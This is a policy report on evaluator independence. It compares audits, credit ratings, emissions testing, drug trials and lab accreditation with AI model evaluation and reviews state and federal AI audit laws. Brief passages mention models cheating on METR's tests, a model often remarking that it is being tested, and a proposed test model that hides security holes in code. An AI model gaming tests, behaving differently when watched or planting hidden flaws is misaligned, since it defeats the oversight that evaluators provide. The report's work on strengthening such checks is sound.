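Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they found that the firms reported higher pollution when the factory hadn't hired them. The improvement therefore wasn't simply a result of better auditors joining the new system.

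The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the researchers also changed who chose the auditor, how much the auditor earned and who checked the work. The flat fee was nearly double the 24,000 rupees that factories in the old system paid on average. Duflo and colleagues expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. Repeat readings would have little effect if auditors could still win customers by being lenient, and a factory could undo the effect of a higher fee by offering the auditor a side payment. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. The results are strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay auditors whom nobody checks, but weaker evidence that changing who pays would be enough to solve the problem.

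*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the project, also describes a separate trial of government inspections. Retired staff of the regulator made extra visits to randomly chosen factories, raising the number of inspections from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution fell about half as much as in the audit experiment, and the fall could be due to chance. The inspectors didn't depend on the factories for money, but their visits rarely led to costly penalties.

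### What happened when Standard & Poor's changed who paid

The history of credit rating comes closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while S&P charged investors. S&P switched to charging issuers in July 1974.

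Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's when S&P charged investors and Moody's charged bond issuers, but no different after S&P also began charging issuers. A general improvement in companies' finances can't easily explain this change, because it should have raised Moody's ratings too.

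S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise saved the issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year. The journal version of *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) reports that only bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality benefited. This makes a conflict of interest a more convincing explanation than a general change in S&P's methods.

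The study shows that ratings rose, but it doesn't show that they became less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings but denies that ending the practice would be enough to make ratings accurate. Investors who already own a bond would also like its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which investor clients' positions biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the rating.

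Rating agencies also sell their customers other services. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* reports that Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings in 2015 and another $1.2 billion from other services. Changing who pays for ratings would not remove the conflict of interest created by selling those other services, just as Accenture would still have its consulting business with Anthropic if it did an evaluation for free.

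### More testers can mean more leniency

A customer can influence a tester even when the fee is fixed. In New York State, licensed private garages test vehicle emissions at a price set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages make much of their money from repairs, so a lenient test can be profitable if it keeps a customer.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million of these tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. If that means a drop from the average return rate of 42% to about 37%, the lost repair work could cost a garage about $50 a year for a car like a Jeep Grand Cherokee, which is more than the fee for the test.

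Bennett and colleagues found that each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so this means garages passed slightly more than one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. Newly opened garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

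Three comparisons make it unlikely that garages near many competitors passed more cars because those cars were cleaner. Competition did not raise pass rates at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. It had almost no effect on pass rates for cars from 2001 onwards, whose test results are harder to manipulate, and no effect for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

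The state audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked or suspended 175 licences, but pass rates still rose with competition. Stricter standards may not help much either. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, studied a state that tightened its emissions limits and found that more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

Brundage and colleagues want the number of AI auditors to grow quickly, and they want standard terms that stop labs from shopping for a lenient one. The New York results suggest that the standard terms should arrive no later than the new auditors. If labs can choose freely among twenty auditors, they will be able to replace a strict one more easily than they can now.

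### Drug companies and the trials they pay for

Evaluators can favour a sponsor without reporting anything false. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

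Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. There was too little evidence on side effects to show whether the two groups differed.

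Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, and better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. But companies can shape the result through the question they ask. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A trial that leaves out competitors' drugs can be excellent and still show little about whether the company's drug is the best available. An AI lab could similarly pay for a careful test of a risk it has already fixed.

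The review can't prove that sponsorship caused the whole difference. Companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, which would make results more favourable without any bias. The pattern also varies by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgical research, of which five found a link with sponsorship and six did not. Lisa Bero, one of the Cochrane review's authors, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

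### Auditors who don't notice their own bias

Some of Gujarat's auditors must have known their reports were false, since they invented pollution readings. Financial auditors make less clear-cut judgements, such as how much of the money customers owe a company will ever be repaid. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals in this position often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. They call the process "moral seduction".

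Experiments by some of the same researchers support part of that paper's theory. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with. The shift appeared in their private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

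Neither honesty nor the threat of punishment offers much protection against bias if auditors believe what they write. Disclosure may not help either. According to the accountant James Martin's summary of their article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that readers can't accurately correct for a conflict of interest they know about, and that disclosing it could make the auditor more biased. They also argue that very little ambiguity is enough to bias a judgement.

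### When does leniency pay?

A simple model shows how money, competition and checking fit together for an evaluator who does weigh up the consequences. Leniency pays when

gain in the chance of keeping the client × value of future business > chance of exposure × loss if exposed.

Suppose a lab has a 50% chance of rehiring an evaluator after a harsh report and an 85% chance after a lenient one. If the future business is worth $5 million to the evaluator, the 35-point increase is worth 0.35 × $5 million = $1.75 million. If a lenient evaluator has a 10% chance of being exposed and would then lose $10 million, the expected cost is 0.1 × $10 million = $1 million. The evaluator's expected net gain from leniency is therefore $750,000.

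If the chance of exposure doubles to 20%, the expected cost of leniency rises to $2 million, and honesty becomes the better choice by $250,000. The two options break even at 17.5%, so with these numbers someone would need to catch slightly more than one lenient report in six.

In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment took away most of an auditor's reward for pleasing a factory, because the factory couldn't rehire the auditor, and repeat readings made exposure more likely. In New York, nearby competitors increased the gain from leniency because a disappointed driver could easily go elsewhere.

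The "future business" can also include access to a lab's next model, so METR's refusal of fees reduces the value of that business without eliminating it. The comparison doesn't account well for unconscious bias, because people can't weigh the risks of something they don't know they are doing.

### How well does the evidence transfer to AI?

AI evaluators have far fewer clients than garages do. The average New York garage tested roughly 600 cars a year, so losing one driver barely affected its income. An evaluator paid equally by four labs would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. But labs have few qualified evaluators to choose from, so a lab that dismissed one for being harsh might struggle to replace it. For now, this should reduce how much an evaluator gains by being lenient.

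AI evaluation also has no agreed true answer to check results against. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same pollutant at the same pipe about ten days after the auditor. But METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities changed greatly depending on how it counted cheating. An evaluator who chose the most convenient way of counting would not be lying, and a second evaluator who chose another couldn't prove the first wrong. This ambiguity makes a biased result less likely to be exposed, and Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore expect unconscious bias to flourish under it.

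Rechecks of AI evaluations are rare and expensive. Repeat readings in Gujarat cost about $180 per factory each year, but a second evaluator of a frontier model needs expert staff, computing power and the lab's permission. By the time someone arranges all this, the lab may have replaced the model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for analysis of the quality of audits. Such reviews could, for example, check a sample of the records behind a conclusion, which could make faulty audits more likely to be exposed even if nobody repeated the full test.

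Reputation is the best reason to expect AI evaluators to behave better than Gujarat's auditors. If exposure would cost METR the $71 million that donors recently committed, even a 2.5% chance of exposure would outweigh the $1.75 million gain in the example. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the engineering colleges that audit Gujarat's largest factories were more honest than private firms because most are nonprofits with reputations to protect, but the researchers had no data on the colleges' audits.

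An evaluator's good reputation protects the public only if the people who pay for evaluations want accuracy. Many of the auditors whom Gujarat's regulator considered the most reputable had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't do accurate work at a profit. Donors who fund METR probably want accurate findings, but a firm that depends on fees from labs has to satisfy those labs, as Arena does when it sells services to the companies it ranks.

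### Has anyone measured payer bias in AI evaluation?

There is no well-established estimate of how much payment changes the findings of AI evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped the links between funders and evaluators but did not measure their effect on results. The simulation in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* used AI models as judges and did not vary who paid them.

There may be too few public evaluations to detect even a fairly large effect. Suppose unpaid evaluators reached a favourable conclusion 60% of the time and paid evaluators 76% of the time, the same gap as in the drug trial example. A researcher would need about 130 evaluations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The funding study covered only about 166 outside evaluations in total. Many of these don't end in a clear verdict, and labs may give paid and unpaid evaluators different kinds of models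 to test.

Accountants have already argued about whether to act before better data arrives. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) argued that doing nothing was the greater risk. They were replying to a critic, Nelson, who wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. The case for caution is somewhat stronger in AI, where a badly designed reform could drive away some of the few people able to do the work. But this concern applies mainly to costly reforms, such as paying all evaluators from a central pool, and less to cheap ones, such as rechecking a sample of reports.

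Researchers could also measure the bias directly without waiting for hundreds of evaluations. They could give a few hundred AI specialists the same ambiguous test records and ask each whether the model was safe to release. The lab would pay a randomly chosen half of the specialists, and a neutral body would pay the rest the same fee. Any consistent difference between the two groups' verdicts would come from who paid them.

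## How do accredited testing laboratories protect their independence?

Like AI labs, companies in other industries pay for tests of their own products. A kettle maker normally hires a testing laboratory to check that its kettles are electrically safe, and it has the same reason as an AI lab to hope for a good result. The main difference is that an outside body also checks the testing laboratory.

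A standards body describes how to test a product, such as a kettle, and a testing laboratory follows that description. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory and confirms that it is competent and impartial for that kind of test. Accreditation bodies from other countries then review that body's work, under an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation launched in 2000. This peer review gives a regulator in one country a reason to trust test results from another.

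The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an American accreditation body. NIST's *Amendment of 15 CFR 285* brought NVLAP's rules into line with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies.

### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

Accreditation bodies judge testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017). The standard applies to every kind of testing, so it covers how to run a laboratory rather than how to carry out any particular test.

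A testing laboratory must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality. It has to keep looking for risks that arise from its owners, managers, staff, contracts and finances, and show how it eliminates or reduces each one. If one manufacturer provided 40% of its income, the laboratory would have to treat that as a possible risk, even though the accreditation standard sets no limit on the share. It might respond by keeping the staff who sign reports away from sales and bonuses.

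Under the standard, relationships with customers and owners don't always threaten impartiality. Its definition of impartiality comes from a standard for certification bodies, but omits "independence" from the original's list of related terms. A manufacturer's in-house testing laboratory can therefore gain accreditation if it manages the risks to its impartiality well enough.

Testing laboratories must also validate any method they invent or use outside its original purpose, which means confirming that it is good enough for the intended use. In ISO/IEC's example, a laboratory with a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water would have to validate it again before using it on human blood serum.

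Accredited laboratories must be able to trace their measurements through an unbroken series of calibrations. A technician checks a scale against a reference weight, which was checked against a more accurate weight, and so on back to the definition of the kilogram. Each comparison has a stated uncertainty. If two laboratories disagree about an object's weight, they can work back through these comparisons to find the error.

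Anyone can complain about a result, including people who aren't customers. The testing laboratory needs a documented process for handling complaints, and someone who did not do the original work must decide or approve the outcome.

But the public may never see the result, because most information about a customer's tests is confidential under the standard. A manufacturer whose kettle fails can usually keep the report private, then fix the design or try another laboratory.

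### How proficiency testing works

Accreditation bodies also want evidence that a testing laboratory gets the right answers. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends portions of the same material to many testing laboratories without telling them the correct result. It then scores each answer with

z = (reported value − accepted value) / standard deviation set for the test.

Suppose the accepted amount of lead in a water sample is 10 micrograms per litre and the standard deviation is 0.5. A testing laboratory that reports 10.6 has a z-score of 1.2, while one that reports 11.8 has a score of 3.6. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one below −3 or above 3 calls for action.

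Kalkar and colleagues propose that organisations meeting ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for proficiency-testing schemes, run similar tests of AI evaluators. Where possible, they would disguise the tests as routine work, as some forensic laboratories do. People who know they are being tested may be unusually careful.

Disguise also matters for detecting leniency. An ordinary proficiency sample comes from an organiser, not a customer, so a testing laboratory gains nothing by making it look good. A laboratory that measures these samples accurately could still favour its customers. An unannounced second measurement of a customer's own product, like the repeat readings in Gujarat, is a better check for such favouritism.

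### What accreditation does about payment

Manufacturers usually choose and pay their testing laboratories, which gives the laboratories a reason to be lenient. Accreditation doesn't remove this conflict of interest, but it makes leniency riskier, because a laboratory that loses its accreditation may lose every customer whose regulator requires it. Accreditation bodies commonly charge the laboratories they inspect, so they too have a reason to be lenient. International peer review is meant to limit this second conflict, but the reviewers also come from accreditation bodies.

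### A government check on encryption products

The United States and Canada add a government review when they buy encryption products. To sell a federal agency a cryptographic module, which is the software or hardware that encrypts data and protects the keys, a vendor normally needs a certificate that the module meets a security standard called FIPS 140-3.

A vendor contracts and pays a testing laboratory to test its cryptographic module. NVLAP accredits these laboratories, and *NVLAP Cryptographic and Security Testing* (Moore, Trapnell and colleagues, 2022) sets out the special requirements for them. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme reviews every submission before it issues a certificate (SafeLogic, *FIPS 140-3*) and charges its own cost-recovery fee (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Management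 Manual*, 2024).

The vendor pays for the test, but the testing laboratory doesn't make the final decision. This matters because some laboratories also help vendors prepare. atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* advertises the official test alongside training, help with the documents, and a check of whether a module is ready for testing. A laboratory that helped write a document has a reason to judge it leniently. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* includes a code of ethics for laboratories, and the government reviewers provide a second check.

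That second check has limits. The reviewers mainly examine the report, so they are more likely to notice a missing test than a convincing but false result. There are also few reviewers. Jason Lawlor (2025), of the security company Lightship, counted about 15 people in the programme and 23 testing laboratories worldwide, some of them first-party.

Government review is also slow. NIST reported a significant backlog in 2022, and Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* says validation takes 18 to 30 months. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading AI labs release a new model about every two months, so a lab might release 9 to 15 models while waiting for a certificate on the first.

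A certificate also covers only the version that the testing laboratory examined. According to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs*, when a vendor repairs a security flaw, the old version keeps its certificate but the repaired version has none. An agency may then have to choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate.

### Who may own a testing laboratory?

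Some regulators restrict ownership as well as conduct. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, adopted rules for laboratories that test phones, routers and other radio equipment. The FCC will not recognise a laboratory if a prohibited owner, such as a company on its national security list, holds 10% or more of it. Laboratories must also report anyone who holds at least 5%.

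The FCC's concern was national security, so the limits don't stop an ordinary phone manufacturer from owning a testing laboratory. But a numerical limit is easier to apply than AEF-1's ban on "control", because nobody has to argue about how much influence a shareholder has. If no AI lab could own 10% or more of an evaluator, including non-voting shares, Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI would break the rule. With a 5% reporting rule, readers would also have known whether Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was large enough to matter.

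Ownership limits wouldn't have covered Alexandr Wang's two jobs at Meta and Scale, or an evaluator's hopes of future work.

### The failure at PIP

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its certifier for years, even though the certifier was a large and experienced company. PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before French authorities took them off the market in 2010.

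TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, had assessed PIP's quality system under European law. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, it visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. The patient who brought the case argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

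The court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. French and German courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland owed the patients compensation. A European regulation adopted in 2017 now requires certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

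PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, but there is little evidence that the payment caused the failure. A certifier with no financial interest in PIP could also have missed the fraud if it had announced its visits and not examined the records or implants. Evaluators who study only the models and files that a lab selects face a similar risk, even if they accept no fee.

Tech Policy Press published an argument for creating trusted AI evaluators, modelled on Germany's TÜV organisations, before a disaster happens. The PIP case shows that a respected certifier needs the power, and preferably the duty, to look for evidence that its client hasn't offered. It doesn't refute the argument, since TÜV organisations test and certify many other products.

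### Certificates for AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the AI standard that covers work most like TÜV Rheinland's at PIP. It sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to control risks from AI. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers the management systems themselves.

An auditor might check that an AI lab has someone responsible for safety, a process for assessing new risks and records of how it responded to incidents. These checks are useful, particularly since many risks arise from how a lab uses its models internally. But a certificate based on these checks doesn't show that a model refuses to help with a biological weapon or behaves honestly when it isn't being monitored. A lab could follow a well-designed procedure and still release a dangerous model because the tests it used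 were poor.

### How AEF-1 compares with ISO/IEC 17025

AEF-1 deals more directly with tests of models. The AI Evaluator Forum published the first version on 4 December 2025. According to Dave and colleagues, the forum's founding members included METR, Transluce, SecureBio and RAND, and the European AI Office endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

| | ISO/IEC 17025 | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The testing laboratory must have the equipment it needs | The evaluator can query the model freely and ideally study its internals, with enough time and computing power |
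| Payment | The customer may pay, but commercial pressure must not compromise impartiality | The tested company may pay, but never according to the result |
| Recusal | The testing laboratory decides how to reduce each risk | Anyone who directly owns shares in the tested company, or whose immediate family does, steps aside |
| Methods | The testing laboratory must use suitable methods and validate new ones | The evaluator chooses the methods and describes them |
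| Disclosure | Customers' information is normally confidential | The evaluator discloses its funding, conflicts, methods, results and limits on access |
| Outside check | An accreditation body | None; evaluators report on their own compliance |

Access needs much more attention in AI evaluation than in product testing. A testing laboratory can ask the manufacturer for a kettle or buy one in a shop, but only the AI lab that developed an unreleased model can supply it. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has sufficient access to be assessed. It can't make an AI lab provide that access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends settling access rights before work starts, so that the AI lab can't narrow them when an evaluator finds something worrying.

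Both standards let the tested company pay its tester. Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on one client. They note that in other fields, concern often arises when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator would need at least seven clients to keep each at or below 15% of its fees, and at least ten for a 10% limit. There are few frontier labs, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could find clients elsewhere.

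AEF-1's recusal rule is clearer than anything in ISO/IEC 17025. An evaluator can check share ownership much more easily than it can judge whether a relationship might affect someone's work. But the rule covers only direct shareholdings, so it doesn't exclude someone who owns part of a lab through an investment fund. Brundage and colleagues would apply their strictest rule to lead auditors and let other specialists contribute if they disclosed their shares. This would keep scarce experts available, although a lead auditor with no shares might depend heavily on a specialist who had some.

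The two standards differ most on disclosure. A testing laboratory can follow ISO/IEC 17025 without making its work public. Under AEF-1, public reports should explain what limited the evaluation. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, says in its reports whether redactions materially affect the conclusions. It also publishes corrections when it finds an error or changes its mind, which AEF-1 does not require.

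But nobody visits an evaluator to check that its AEF-1 declaration is true. The AI Evaluator Forum lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio among AEF-1's early adopters, and all three helped found the Forum. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying independent watchdogs to compare published assessments with AEF-1. These watchdogs could spot missing disclosures, but they might not notice false ones without access to contracts and staff records.

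### What AI testing still lacks

A testing laboratory can buy reference materials to check its work, such as a liquid with a certified amount of lead. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent. Someone could train an open-weight model to have a known flaw and give identical copies to several evaluators. Suppose the model puts a hidden security hole in its code on 2% of coding tasks. An evaluator that examines 20 tasks has about a 33% chance of encountering the flaw, and one that examines 100 has about an 87% chance.

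Such a model would test whether evaluators search thoroughly and recognise what they find. It might be a poor measure of their ability to find a natural flaw in a more capable model, especially one that can detect when it is being tested. Organisers would also need to keep the flaw secret and replace it after each round.

The joint tests by national AI institutes are the closest existing parallel to proficiency testing, but only some of the institutes ran the models. A proficiency test would require every institute to run the same model separately and submit its result before seeing the others' results.

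Even then, evaluators would need methods that support their conclusions. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied by a factor of about 25 depending on how METR counted cheating, so careful evaluators could disagree that widely without miscalculating. A proficiency test would reveal the disagreement but not which answer was right.

Kalkar and colleagues make this distinction between a skilled evaluator and a valid method. They point to forensic science, where researchers review the evidence behind a technique as well as the competence of the people using it. They also cite nuclear regulators, who compare computer models' predictions with experimental data. An equivalent study in AI could check whether models that behave well in tests also behave well in ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra's frequent remarks about being in a test show why evaluators can't assume this.

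An AI developer can also alter a model's safeguards, tools or instructions after an evaluation, whereas a kettle stays much the same after it leaves the factory. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each certificate, such as the model version and safety settings, and reviewing or downgrading the certificate when something important changes. Evaluators would still need a way to learn about changes, and the field would have to agree on which ones matter.

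AI has no established accreditation body for organisations that evaluate models. Kalkar and colleagues say that the criteria and institutions needed to accredit or certify AI evaluators do not exist. Some American states have started to designate verification organisations, but these states also have few settled methods for judging them.

Dubai's financial centre is a partial exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on testing and assessment and found that 90 allowed or required self-assessment, while 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party. The Dubai centre had the most explicit system for third-party certification, but it adapted that system from data protection rules rather than building it to test frontier models. Its accreditor is a data protection commissioner who uses existing powers over certification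 bodies.

### Should accreditation wait for better methods?

Accrediting evaluators now could make weak tests harder to replace. If an accreditation body approved one set of questions about biological weapons, AI developers might train their models to do well on it while the danger remained. Evaluators might also keep using the approved questions after finding better ones, because an unfamiliar method could put their accreditation at risk.

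Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger. They want a consistent audit process but say that standardisation "should not lock in immature practices". They add that traditional standards take years to update, while AI can change within months. NIST is planning a standard on testing and evaluating AI, and it similarly expects the draft to offer a general framework rather than detailed instructions because the methods are changing so quickly.

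But an accreditation body could apply rules on impartiality before there is agreement on how to measure a model, such as how to count cheating in METR's tests. It could already examine an evaluator's contracts, sources of income and staff shareholdings. It could also check whether anyone with a conflict of interest worked on a report, whether an AI lab could veto the findings, and whether the published disclosures were accurate.

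ISO/IEC 17025 supports this reply because it has never prescribed a single way to test every product. Its 2017 edition gave laboratories more freedom by replacing some detailed instructions with requirements about results. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the same edition also made the rules on impartiality clearer.

Kalkar and colleagues would first assess evaluators on what an outside body can check now, including expertise and documented quality controls, and require validated methods as they become available. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels and separate endorsements for specialisms such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. A small evaluator could start with a narrow approval, without the staff of a large auditing company. The European AI Office has also begun this work. In June 2026 the European Commission asked experts, in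 its *Call for participants* (2026), how independent external evaluators should be and what qualifications they should have.

Early accreditation could still mislead readers, because many would assume that an accredited evaluator's findings were reliable. The accreditation body could reduce that risk by stating on the certificate and in every report that it had checked the evaluator's independence but not the validity of its tests.

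## Which laws and funding schemes would separate evaluators from labs?

Even if every evaluator were accredited, a lab could still choose and pay the one it preferred. In 2026, American states began to pass laws about the relationship between labs and evaluators, and Congress took up a bill. So far, legislators have done more to define a good evaluator than to stop labs from choosing their own.

### Who must hire an evaluator?

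Illinois has the strictest law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, resembles earlier laws in California and New York but adds a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 and cover companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A wealthy lab that built a dangerous model with less computing power would not be audited. Brundage and colleagues instead define frontier AI by its performance, because computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do.

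In Illinois, the lab picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This rule should stop Scale AI from auditing Meta, which owns 49% of Scale, even though Meta's shares carry no votes. Goodfire wouldn't be barred from auditing OpenAI, even if Anthropic still holds shares in Goodfire.

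The Illinois auditor can see unredacted copies of everything the lab publishes under the law, and the lab must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit covers compliance, such as whether the lab followed its own safety framework and reported incidents, which an auditor could probably check without testing a model. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a covered company's revenue.

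California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate evaluators but don't require any lab to use them. Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The law lets an IVO charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also consider whether the IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on that company.

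A company might volunteer for an audit because a court can consider it as relevant evidence, though not as conclusive proof, if someone sues over harm from the company's AI. An earlier draft, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), went much further and would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. The legislature dropped this presumption, which would have made many labs want a certificate but would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable.

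In May 2026, a Connecticut law, HB 5222, created a voluntary pilot that offers a similar reward. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state can approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against its risk standards, and that verified companies can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

The federal FRONTIER Act would require audits of labs and license evaluators. According to BillTrack50, large labs would undergo yearly audits, and very large ones would also face continuing assessments by licensed IVOs. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the revenue thresholds as $50 million and $5 billion, and says the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would monitor the market's capacity. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

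The sponsors developed the bill as part of a broader framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A June draft of that framework would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Such immunity would stop a lab from suing an evaluator over a harsh report, but it would also protect an evaluator who carelessly let a dangerous model through.

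In the European Union, labs that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to independent external evaluations, including after a model reaches the market. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that the commitment applies only if the company can find qualified evaluators. That exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also gives companies a reason not to search hard for them. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

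The White House Accord has the nearest deadline. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. Kalkar and colleagues regard the accord as self-regulation, which they compare to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

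| Rule | Who must undergo outside review | Who picks or approves the evaluator | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Labs above the computing and revenue thresholds | The lab picks | Yearly from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | The state approves IVOs; customers pick | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Customers pick a registered auditor | Registration compulsory from January 2029 |
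| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | The state approves up to five | Pilot created in May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Large and very large labs | The Commerce Department licenses IVOs | Introduced in July 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories that can find a qualified evaluator | The signatory finds one | In use |
| White House Accord | Six companies that agreed to it | The company picks | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

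### Rules on jobs, shares and consulting

California's AB 1405 has the most detailed rules on conflicts of interest. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The table compares the law's text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), with the proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

| | AB 1405 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
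| Fees from the tested company | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed for now, without heavy dependence on one client |
| Moving from lab to auditor | 12 months away from audits of matters the person had a material part in | A cooling-off period |
| Moving from auditor to lab | No job talks during the audit | A cooling-off period |
| Shares in the lab | None that would be expected to impair independence | Lead auditors hold none directly; others disclose theirs |
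| Other services | No auditing of the auditor's own work | Strict separation of auditing and consulting |

A METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company. The ban on job talks would forbid this in a compliance audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature removed that clause, so an auditor can apply for a job at the lab as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of these.

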